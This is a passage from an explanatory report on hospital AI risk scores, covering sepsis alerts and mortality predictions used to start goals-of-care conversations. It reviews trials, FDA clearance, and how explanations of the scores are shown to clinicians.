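A separate study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

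All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares two responses to alerts and can't show what would have happened without TREWS. The patients with prompt confirmations may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their survival. In an invented example, 1,000 patients with sepsis have alerts, and confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Half the patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and half have sepsis that is hard to recognize and a 20% risk.

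| | Obvious sepsis | Hard to recognize | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 600 patients, 80 deaths (13.3%) |
| Alert not confirmed | 100 patients, 10 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths | 400 patients, 70 deaths (17.5%) |

Patients with confirmed alerts had 24% lower mortality only because doctors more often confirmed alerts for patients with obvious sepsis, who were less likely to die anyway.

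Adjustment removes this bias if the record shows which patients had sepsis that was hard to recognize, but the record may leave out how a patient looked or what the family told the doctor. Clinicians dismissed alerts more often for sicker patients, which gives some reason for concern. The study adjusted for severity, but probably not fully.

Prompt confirmation may also have accompanied better care without causing it, because both could depend on the doctor's own judgment and workload. A doctor who already suspected sepsis might have ordered antibiotics just as quickly without the alert, in which case clicking "confirm" only recorded that suspicion. A doctor with too many patients might have been late both in answering alerts and in treating patients.

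TREWS plausibly saved lives, because earlier antibiotics can help patients with sepsis and some clinicians said the system drew their attention to patients. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the study provides even less evidence about whether the stars helped. Even if the alerts caused the whole 18.7% reduction in mortality, the page might have worked just as well without stars.

Later accounts state the result more strongly. *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* (2026), a company announcement in Health IT Outcomes, says patients are 18% less likely to die "when clinicians act on Bayesian's alerts in time", which readers could easily take to mean that acting on the alerts causes the whole reduction. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes the research as a trial that showed reduced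 mortality, but the researchers observed what clinicians chose to do and did not randomly assign patients. The commentary also credits much of TREWS's success to the clinicians who helped design it. The interviews partly support this, but nobody tested the effect of clinicians' involvement separately from the system's accuracy or hospitals' support for it.

### The FDA clearance

On April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from a University of Minnesota research center, identifies the device as TREWS. According to the brief, this type of clearance means the FDA considers a device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The clearance summary does not use the name TREWS, and the device may have changed since the hospital studies, so those studies' results may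 not apply exactly to the cleared device.

The validation study covered 7,732 visits to four hospitals, and physicians reviewed every case that a computer hadn't marked as clearly free of sepsis. The device flagged 185 of 233 patients with sepsis (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset, and did not flag 89.5% of patients without sepsis. The target was for the lower end of each 95% confidence interval to exceed 80%, but the lower end for patients with sepsis was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the device based on its overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags.

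One patient can have several flags, and only 221 of the 1,895 flags (11.7%) came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins confirmed 38% of evaluated alerts, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 38% was counted by patient and based on the treating clinician's opinion, while the 11.7% was counted by flag and based on a later review. Most flags from the cleared device are still likely to be false or badly timed.

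The clearance summary does not explain how the software chooses the contributing factors it shows with each flag, or say whether it still uses stars. The summary reports that the device passed tests of comprehension and usability for critical tasks, but it does not report any test of whether the factors help clinicians recognize a false flag.

This matters more if the device finds patients who don't yet look sick, as the company emphasizes in its announcement in Health IT Outcomes. The interviewed clinicians had used a version that alerted only after signs of organ dysfunction appeared, and they valued being able to check an alert at the bedside. Examining a patient who looks well may do less to show whether the alert is right, so clinicians may depend more on the listed factors.

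The developers have a financial interest in favorable results. Suchi Saria, who co-wrote the interview and adoption studies, is founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health. A license agreement entitles Saria, Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins University to a share of revenue, and the university owns part of the company. In September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, had approved an add-on payment for the device. The researchers disclosed their interests, which don't make the recorded responses wrong, but a study by people with no stake in TREWS would be more convincing, especially on mortality.

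### A test of the stars

TREWS is good evidence that clinicians will respond to most alerts without studying the reasons for each one, at least when they can examine the patient and have seen the system work. Training, feedback and well-timed alerts may therefore do more to get hospital staff to use a risk score than a more detailed factor list would.

Every TREWS page contained the list of measurements and the stars, so clinicians' use of the system doesn't show that a hospital could remove the explanation. The developers suggest that showing the context of an alert may have increased its use. The list of values may have been more useful than the stars, since a doctor can check them against the patient without knowing anything about the model.

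A hospital could test this by hiding the stars on a random half of its alerts. Physicians who didn't know which version the clinician had seen would decide which patients had sepsis. In two years, clinicians at the five hospitals evaluated 20,640 alerts for patients without sepsis, so each version would have had about 10,000. If responses to different alerts were independent, that would be enough to detect a drop from 25% to 23% in the share of false alerts that clinicians confirmed. But the same clinicians would answer many of the alerts, so a real trial would need a larger difference or more time. The hospital would also have to check that the stars didn't make clinicians dismiss more true alerts.

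## When and where should an explanation appear on a busy ward?

Most of the time spent reading explanations goes to false alerts. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and its sepsis model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The model sends correct alerts for 40 of the patients with sepsis and false alerts for 95 of the other 950. If each explanation takes 45 seconds to read, clinicians spend about 100 minutes on all 135 alerts, including 71 minutes on the false ones.

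The explanations could still save time overall. If checking on a patient after a false alert takes 15 minutes, staff would recover the 100 minutes by dismissing seven false alerts without going to the bedside. But the experiments with wrong predictions provide little evidence that factor lists help clinicians do this, and the harm from mistakenly dismissing one of the 40 correct alerts could outweigh the benefit of the time saved.

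The time each nurse needs also depends on how many share the reading. Thirty nurses would each need less than four minutes, while one nurse who monitors all 1,000 patients would need about a seventh of a 12-hour shift. Shorter displays also save time. Two clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study took an average of 17 seconds to read a SHAP chart. At that speed, the total would fall to 38 minutes.

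Forty-five seconds hardly matters for any one patient, even in septic shock, for which guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour. The difficulty is the number of alerts and the work they interrupt.

### How many alerts need explaining

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving many useless ones. Epic's first sepsis model is a well-known example of the risk. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 6,971 of them, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, and in 183 of these the patient had not received timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each one in which a faster response might have helped.

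The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic had reported better results. Epic developed the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognized it, while the Michigan researchers excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened.

The 2021 study inferred the risk of fatigue from the number of alerts and did not measure whether staff stopped reading them. More alerts don't always mean less attention. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians who had evaluated another TREWS alert in the past 30 days dismissed fewer true alerts than those who had not.

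Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions using 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems.

| | First version, 2021 study | First version, 2026 study | Second version, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
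| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the first column isn't directly comparable with the others. The second version was clearly better than the first at all four sites. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In a similar test by Kamran and colleagues, the first version did no better than chance.

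The 60% sensitivity doesn't account for patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, though. The researchers excluded them because the second version can't score patients reliably that early without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

Repeated alerts give staff more to read. Epic's model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for eight hours could set off 32 alerts. If every high score produced an alert, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours before sepsis. At 45 seconds per alert, they would spend 16 to 26 minutes reading for each correct alert, compared with two and a half minutes in the first example.

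Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts about the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated a rule that blocked further alerts about a patient for eight hours. It substantially reduced the total, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate. A deterioration tool described by the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) pages a team of nurses, then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. One of Duke's hospitals gets about 2.3 of these pages a day, few enough for a nurse to read every explanation in under two minutes.

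Suppressing later alerts can hide new information, however. If an alert at noon lists fast breathing and the patient's blood pressure drops at 2 p.m., a six-hour rule would suppress the second alert even though its reasons are different. An exception for a sharp rise in the score would probably be sensible.

Improving the model can save more time than shortening the explanation. At Virtua Health, Mahyoub and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 6% for their sepsis model after deployment, compared with 30% for the commercial model the hospitals had used. Among 950 patients without sepsis, that means 228 fewer false alerts, which would take almost three hours to read at 45 seconds each. The 6% comes from the developers' own evaluation, which used billing categories to decide who had sepsis, so another hospital might not get the same result.

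Many hospitals have not moved to the second, better version of the Epic model either. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the first version.

### Five places for an explanation

*Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* (Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of alert. A hard stop blocks the user's work, sometimes until a senior colleague overrides it. A soft stop lets the user continue after entering a response. A passive alert doesn't interrupt the user and may be just a mark in a list of patients. An explanation can appear inside an interrupting alert or somewhere less intrusive.

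| Place | Who reads it, and when | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Inside an interrupting alert | The nurse or doctor using the record, in the middle of another task | Mostly the model's accuracy and the number of alerts |
| One click away | A clinician who has noticed the score and wants the reasons | Responses to alerts and opinions of the display (TREWS) |
| On the patient list | Nurses and doctors deciding whose chart to open | Deaths and length of stay (CONCERN) |
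| On a passive display | Anyone on the ward who looks at it | Deaths and emergencies (a cardiology trial) |
| Through a nurse | A nurse, who then calls a physician | Opinions of the calls (Sepsis Watch at Duke) |

An interrupting alert is the surest way to show someone an explanation, but they may have opened the chart for another reason, such as giving a painkiller. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an alert in two children's emergency departments that interrupts the nurse and prompts a huddle, a short team meeting about the patient. The researchers tested the model's accuracy, but not whether a different message would have led to better decisions.

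Less intrusive displays are easier to miss. In *Enhancing in Hospital Patient Safety With the Epic Deterioration Index*, Willis, Beacom and colleagues report that a non-interrupting deterioration alert did not fit well into nurses' work, partly because of where the information appeared.

Lazzarino and colleagues interviewed 22 nurses and consultants at three English hospital trusts and observed staff at two of them. When a sepsis alert appeared, one emergency consultant searched the patient's chart for the observations that had triggered it, then checked whether they fitted the patient's condition. A short list of the triggering values would spare clinicians who work this way the search. Another consultant, responsible for about 60 patients, used the alerts to see where the danger was in the department. That requires a quick overview of all the patients, and 60 factor lists would get in the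 way.

Participants generally thought the alerts were less useful to experienced staff and in units with more senior clinicians per patient. An explanation may therefore be more useful on a general ward at night than in intensive care, though the interviews did not test this.

### A phone call from a nurse

Sepsis Watch is a deep learning model that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used in its emergency department. It estimated hourly how likely a patient was to meet the hospital's sepsis criteria within the next four hours. Rapid response nurses monitored the patients remotely on a tablet, where each patient had a colored card: black for those who already met the criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. For patients with black or red cards, a nurse reviewed the chart and phoned the emergency physician.

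The model did not explain its predictions, so the nurses put together their own reasons. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. One nurse said that in a typical call they would mention the patient's cough and the tests already ordered, then ask whether the physician was thinking of sepsis. The nurse included these details to show that someone had read the chart. The details could help the physician judge the patient but not explain why the model had given a high score.

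One physician worked out part of the model's behavior anyway, after noticing that a call from Sepsis Watch seemed to come an hour after every blood culture order. A factor list with "blood culture ordered" at the top could have shown the connection on the first call.

Physicians were still interrupted after the nurse's review. "Every single call we get is completely disruptive to workflow," one physician said, adding that calls with no new information were even less helpful. Calls could also come late. Nurses often waited for more data before they felt confident enough to phone, and one nurse said it could take an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with other patients.

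Nurses trusted the model more than physicians did. The nurses had received in-person training and data on the program's success, while physicians had heard about the program in meetings and by email. The interviews were voluntary, and four of the 15 participants had helped design the program, so opinions across the department may have been less favorable.

Relaying alerts through a nurse saves physicians' time only if the nurse can filter them. If a nurse read all 135 explanations in the first example and correctly set aside 60 of the false alerts, physicians would get 75 calls, more than half of them about patients with sepsis. But if the nurse has to call about every high-risk patient, the nurse spends time reading the explanations and every alert still interrupts a physician.

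### Scores that wait for someone to look

CONCERN puts its colored score in the patient list that nurses and prescribers see when they log in. Double-clicking the score opens a screen that shows the contributing factors, the score's trend over up to 72 hours, and how the patient compares with others in the hospital (Rossetti et al., 2024, supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). Clicking a factor brings up the underlying data. A nurse can therefore see the color at a glance and go on to the records only if there is a reason to.

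The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. Across about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The American Medical Informatics Association reports that the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN and that stays were more than half a day shorter.

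This is stronger evidence of benefit than the observational results for TREWS, and CONCERN offered an explanation. But units without CONCERN had neither the explanation nor the color-coded score. The color alone might have prompted staff to visit the right patients, and the hospitals also trained their staff and held meetings about the system. To measure what the explanation added, the trial would have needed a third group of units that saw the color but couldn't open the list of factors.

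*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a passive display on an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery ward at the University of Virginia. The display used data from continuous heart monitoring to show how each patient's risk was changing. Staff learned how to use it but did not have to respond to it. Across 10,422 inpatient visits, the display did not improve the main outcome, which combined death with emergencies such as cardiac arrest and urgent transfer to intensive care.

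A risk trajectory can show that a patient got worse at 3 a.m., but not which measurements changed. We can't tell whether adding those measurements to the display would have helped, because the trial compared the display only with usual care.

Clinicians also moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, which interfered with the comparison. Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that sicker patients tended to move towards the display, and the analysis stopped counting patients once they moved. If this removed the sickest patients from the control group, that group would have looked healthier, which could have hidden a benefit of the display. The moves also suggest that staff thought the display was useful.

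The two trials don't prove that a patient list is a better place than a separate display. They used different models on different kinds of wards, and the CONCERN trial was about six times as large.

### Alerts that bring people together

Two studies of the Epic Deterioration Index tested alerts that called for a specific response. The first, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), took place on four general medicine units at Stanford. When a patient's score crossed 65, the software alerted the nurse and doctors, who were supposed to discuss the patient together.

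The placement suited how doctors and nurses worked. According to the study protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, doctors moved between many units and read records on mobile devices, while nurses spent most of the day in one unit. A message on the doctor's phone could reach both groups sooner than a notice on a desktop computer.

According to a Stanford handout, doctors received a message that the patient had a 1 in 5 risk of needing intensive care or a rapid response team in the next 6 to 18 hours, with an instruction to meet the nurse. After the meeting, the doctors noted the likely reason for the deterioration. So the people at the meeting had to supply the clinical explanation, and they could draw on what they had seen at the bedside as well as on the patient's record.

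The researchers compared patients whose scores peaked just below and just above the threshold. The two groups should be similar, except that only the second set off an alert. Among 963 such patients, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the share who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the result applies only to patients near the threshold. In the full paper, the researchers report no significant reduction in deaths and stress that they evaluated the model, the alerts and the teamwork as a package.

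The second study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey, where the software contacted the rapid response team automatically. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier* reports that the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

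According to a 2024 account in Becker's Hospital Review, these alerts were text messages that gave the team the main reason for each alert. The health system sent them to the team instead of the bedside nurse and the patient's own doctor to avoid delays and extra work for those two. The reason is probably more useful to a team that has never met the patient than to a nurse who has been there all night.

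But the study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care could have contributed. The unadjusted odds of death fell by 24% and the adjusted odds by 18%, which suggests that the later patients were at somewhat lower risk to begin with. The researchers attribute the improvement to staff education, greater awareness and the two kinds of alert together. No group of patients had the same automatic calls without the stated reason, so the effect of stating the reason is unknown.

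Automatic calls make particular sense for this model because its warnings can come late. At the high-risk thresholds in Edelson and colleagues' comparison, the median time from warning to event was one hour for the Epic Deterioration Index, eight hours for NEWS and 11 hours for eCART. A nurse who checks a patient list every two hours could miss a one-hour warning but would probably see an eight-hour one in time.

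### Fitting the explanation to the moment

No trial has compared the five placements, so any recommendation rests partly on judgment. A reasonable design would show only the score and whether it is rising or falling on the patient list, because staff use the list to choose among patients. A message to someone's phone could add one or two abnormal values and when they were measured. The full factor list could be one click away for the person who has to decide about the patient.

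Because retraining can change the top factor, a message that names only one item should probably name a group, such as "kidney function".

Putting the list behind a click lets staff decide when to read it. If they opened a quarter of the 135 explanations, reading them would take about 25 minutes instead of 100. However, they may open the list only for alerts that surprise them, and many false alerts are unsurprising. The display could open the list automatically in the few cases where checking is most likely to help, such as when a single new measurement accounts for most of the score and might be a typing error.

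### US rules on explanations and urgent decisions

US law links explanations to the time available to read them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

For such a review, the FDA's 2022 guidance asks developers to describe in plain language the inputs, the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. A list of five factors would provide only a small part of this information.

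The same guidance excludes software for time-critical decisions, such as sepsis alarms, from the exemption. The FDA is concerned that clinicians in a hurry are more likely to accept a suggestion and may not have time to consider other information. A sepsis alarm therefore can't qualify for the exemption just because a company adds a better explanation. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its treatment of some software that offers a single recommendation, but it still reviews sepsis alerts as devices, including the one from Bayesian Health. A readmission score that a planner reads days before discharge could more easily meet the condition about independent review, but it would also have to meet the law's other conditions.

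Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required companies that supply predictive models with their certified health record software to give users information such as each model's intended use, training data and test results. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements.

The rule concerns the model as a whole and doesn't require reasons for an individual patient's score. The information it requires is most useful before a ward starts using a model, when the hospital can still choose another one or set a different threshold, but it can't replace a local test. At the four health systems in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a threshold that suits one hospital could miss many patients at another.

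## How should a mortality prediction be explained when it prompts a talk about goals of care?

A high risk of death in the next six or twelve months usually calls for a conversation rather than urgent treatment. In a serious illness conversation, a clinician asks what the patient understands about the illness, what matters most to them and what treatment they would want if they got sicker. The clinician may also suggest palliative care, which relieves pain, breathlessness and distress. Patients can receive it alongside treatment meant to prolong life.

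Conversations about goals of care often come too late or not at all. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* cites a survey in which 70% of Californians said they would prefer to die at home, though only 30% of deaths in the state in 2009 were at home. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, a 2023 study, gives two reasons for using predicted mortality to choose whom to talk to: clinicians have little time, and they find it hard to pick out the right patients.

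### Reminders in Pennsylvania cancer clinics

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested this approach at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email showing how many conversations about goals of care they had recently had, compared with their colleagues. The email linked to a list of their highest-risk patients with appointments the following week, limited to six patients, each with a risk of at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider having the conversation, unless the clinician had opted out.

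The list described these patients as ones "who may benefit from" a conversation. It identified them, gave the author and date of any earlier conversation, and included a box for opting out of the text message. Manz and colleagues don't mention a risk score or contributing factors on the list, so clinicians apparently acted on the model's selection of patients without seeing the factors behind it. They had all trained with a conversation guide, and they could judge from their own knowledge of the patient whether the suggestion made sense.

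The clinics switched to the new system at randomly assigned times. In the first months, the share of high-risk visits with a documented conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported results after 40 weeks.

| | Usual care | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation documented, high-risk visits | 3.4% | 13.5% |
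| Conversation documented, other visits | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The last four rows cover only patients who died. Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last two weeks of life rarely helps, so the drop in its use is encouraging, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Only 24 patients in the usual-care group received these drugs so late. The odds were about 30% lower in the raw figures and 75% lower after the researchers adjusted for clinic and time period. The other three outcomes did not change significantly, and the trial didn't measure patients' mood or quality of life.

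The trial also couldn't separate the effects of the emails, the list and the texts. A later trial, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), kept the text reminders for all 4,450 high-risk patients and, for some, added weekly comparisons with colleagues, a short questionnaire for patients, or both. Within six months, 11.2% of patients with reminders alone had a documented conversation, compared with 11.5% when either the comparisons or the questionnaire was added and 14.1% when both were. The comparisons did little by themselves, which suggests that the list and the texts produced most of the original increase.

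The model also left 622 (44%) of the 1,417 patients who died during the 40 weeks out of the high-risk group. Some cancer patients' predicted risk rises only shortly before death, and *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* (2021) concludes that these patients may not benefit from such models. Explaining the scores of flagged patients would not help patients the model misses.

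### What Stanford showed its staff

In *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning*, Avati, Jung and colleagues at Stanford (2017) trained a neural network to predict death 3 to 12 months ahead, mostly from counts of diagnosis, procedure, prescription and visit codes. To list the factors behind a prediction, their software deleted every occurrence of one code at a time from the patient's record, ran the model again and recorded how far the probability fell.

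Removing one factor at a time is much like replacing one value at a time, which can count combined effects more than once. Here it undercounted them. One 81-year-old patient had a predicted risk of 94.6%, but the top factor, a history of bladder cancer, contributed only 0.5 percentage points, and all 15 listed factors together contributed less than 2. Other codes probably carried much of the same information, so deleting one changed little, and single changes may also have less effect on a prediction so close to 100%. Setting the patient's age to zero lowered the risk by 0.1 points. A doctor who took the list literally would conclude that almost nothing in the record explained the prediction.

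Another patient had a predicted risk of death of 90.9% and lived for more than a year. The largest factor was the number of scans, at 22 points, followed by cancer that had spread to the liver, at 13. The cancer is an obvious reason to talk about goals of care, but the number of scans would be a strange reason to give because it mostly reflects how closely doctors were following the patient.

A patient who scores high and survives the year counts as a false positive for the mortality model but may still have been a good choice for a conversation about goals of care. Palliative care staff reviewed the charts of 50 patients with very high scores and judged all 50 suitable for referral, whether or not they had died within the year. The review included no patients with low scores, so it can't show how well the model separated those who needed palliative care from those who didn't. *The PALLI-AI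 Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI tools in palliative care, has developers consider whether mortality is an acceptable stand-in for need. A patient with severe pain and years to live may need palliative care more than someone who is close to death and comfortable.

When Stanford began using a 12-month mortality model on its general medicine service in July 2020, staff saw a flag on the patient list, with no percentage or contributing factors. Li, Smith and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* that the team hadn't tuned the model to give accurate percentages and didn't think staff needed percentages to work together. Double-clicking the flag opened a form for the goals-of-care conversation.

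With the Epic Deterioration Index, by contrast, the same team showed clinicians how much each measurement contributed, so they could check whether a surprising prediction came from a wrong or outdated entry. The difference may be partly accidental, because Epic's tool came with this feature. Checking the data matters for mortality predictions too, because a doctor might begin a frightening conversation for no reason if someone had entered another patient's cancer diagnosis in the record.

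The model flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays. Because staff time was limited, Stanford aimed for a documented conversation in only 10% of the flagged stays, and it sustained that rate. Physicians often complained that they learned nothing new from the model, yet they often hadn't had the conversation. Li and colleagues concluded that the flag was useful mainly because it gave the whole team a reason to act. Staff other than physicians, such as occupational therapists, contributed to 42% of the completed conversations, though only physicians were supposed to discuss prognosis. A list of contributing factors would add little for a doctor who already agrees that the patient is seriously ill.

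Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting to Increase Advance Care* (2023) describes a weekly email that gave clinicians at Stanford's cancer clinics a predicted survival range, such as 6 to 12 months, for each patient with metastatic cancer. The clinics taught clinicians about the model's limitations and advised against using it for treatment decisions. Trained care coaches without a clinical background phoned the patients and discussed everything except prognosis.

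### A heart-failure alert that changed nothing

Unlike the Pennsylvania approach, the REVEAL-HF trial showed clinicians the risk without asking for a particular response. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) reports that the trial randomly assigned 3,124 patients hospitalized with heart failure in the Yale New Haven system. Clinicians for half of the patients saw an alert with the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year. The Hospitalist reports that the alert appeared when clinicians entered orders and included a color-coded bar running from very low to very high risk.

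Death or a return to hospital occurred in 38.9% of patients with alerts and 39.3% of those without. Drug prescriptions, implanted defibrillators and referrals to palliative care didn't differ significantly either. The lead investigator, Tariq Ahmad, said the results cast doubt on whether accurate prognostic information alone improves decisions, and acknowledged that many clinicians may pay little attention to alerts.

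Several differences could explain why Pennsylvania's reminders worked and these alerts didn't. The reminders prompted clinicians to take one specific action they had trained for, on the morning they would see the patient. The heart-failure alerts left clinicians to decide what to do about a 12% risk. They also covered everyone in the group assigned to alerts, with a median of nine alerts per patient. About three quarters of the trial's patients had a predicted risk below 15% and only about 6% were above 30%, so the alert was likely to prompt a talk about dying for few of them.

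The trials also had different goals. The heart-failure researchers expected better use of drugs to reduce deaths and readmissions, according to *Risk Evaluation and Its Impact on Clinical Decision Making and Outcomes*, Veeva's copy of the trial's registration. The Pennsylvania trial counted conversations, which are much easier to change. Most of its outcomes near the end of life didn't improve either, so the two trials differ less than they first seem to.

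Two other heart-failure trials suggest that naming an action helps only in some settings. I.M. Matters' *EHR alerts may help boost guideline-directed therapy for heart failure* (2022) reports that alerts to clinicians raised prescriptions of recommended drugs for outpatients by more than 40%. But MDedge's *EHR nudges a bust for boosting guideline-directed meds in acute HF* (2023) reports that personalized drug alerts did not raise them for patients in hospital. Hospital doctors may be too busy with the acute illness, or may prefer to leave long-term treatment to the patient's regular doctor.

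None of these trials compared a mortality prediction with and without its contributing factors. They show that clinicians can act on an unexplained prediction and ignore a prediction that gives a precise risk.

### A reason to talk

Factors that staff can't change are less of a problem here than on a readmission list, because age, metastatic cancer and repeated admissions are good reasons to ask patients what they want.

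A wrong mortality flag also has different consequences from a false sepsis alert, which can lead to an unnecessary antibiotic. In Stanford's validation data, 60% of flagged patients died within a year. If a doctor asks the other 40% about their goals, some may be distressed, but others may be glad to have had the conversation while they were well enough to think about it. A lower threshold is therefore reasonable for conversations, provided clinicians don't treat the flag as a certain prediction of how long the patient will live.

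Clinicians also have more time to read an explanation. The Pennsylvania list arrived days before the appointment, so a doctor could have spent two minutes on it without delaying urgent care. The best use of that time would be checking whether the main factors are correct and current.

The predicted risk itself may be worth showing to the doctor. Manz and colleagues cite evidence that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a 2025 experiment with written cases, 51 oncologists estimated prognosis more accurately after seeing a survival estimate from a hypothetical "black-box" model. But a reminder is probably more useful than a number when a doctor already knows that a patient's prognosis is poor and is putting off the conversation.

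### What to tell the patient

A patient may ask why the doctor is raising goals of care now. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of death for a 78-year-old woman with heart failure, and her factor list contains three admissions since spring, poor kidney function, age, 14 scans and two missed appointments. The three admissions would be a good reason to talk even if the prediction were wrong, so the doctor could mention them and ask what would matter most to her if she became sicker.

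Reading the patient the whole list of factors would be a mistake. She might think that her missed appointments had shortened her life, when the model had learned only that patients who miss appointments die more often. If the model is well calibrated, "60%" means that about 60 of 100 patients with similar records would die within the year, but it can't show whether she will be one of them. If she asks whether something prompted the conversation, an honest answer would mention the computer model.

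*Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* reports interviews from 2025 with 19 oncology clinicians (physicians, advanced practice providers, nurses and social workers) about a model that predicts death within six months. They thought an objective prediction could ease clinicians' distress about planning care at the end of life and give patients time to put their affairs in order and plan cultural rituals. They also worried that poor communication would upset patients and that the model wouldn't keep up with new cancer treatments.

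In Takvorian and colleagues' 2024 Pennsylvania trial, 88% of the patients who answered a questionnaire wanted to know "all the details" from their care team. But 62% were also willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer, so a doctor can't assume that a patient who wants the facts would choose less treatment. The questionnaire didn't cover risk scores or contributing factors. Only 1,166 of the 2,267 patients assigned to it answered, and the rest may have wanted to know less.

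The ethics board for the Pennsylvania trials waived informed consent because it considered the risk minimal. Patients could have a serious illness conversation without knowing that an algorithm had chosen them for it. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a 2026 review, found that studies rarely discussed consent specific to AI or how to communicate with participants about it. There is little evidence about whether patients would want to know that an algorithm was involved, or whether hearing the factors behind its prediction would help them.

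### When a prediction makes itself come true

A mortality prediction can change the outcome it predicts. In this invented example, a model gives each of 100 intensive care patients a 70% risk of death, but only 40 would die with full treatment. Doctors see the score and tell the families that recovery is unlikely. For half the patients, the families agree to stop intensive treatment.

| | Patients | Deaths with full treatment | Deaths after doctors see the score |
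|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive treatment continues | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Intensive treatment stops | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 70 |

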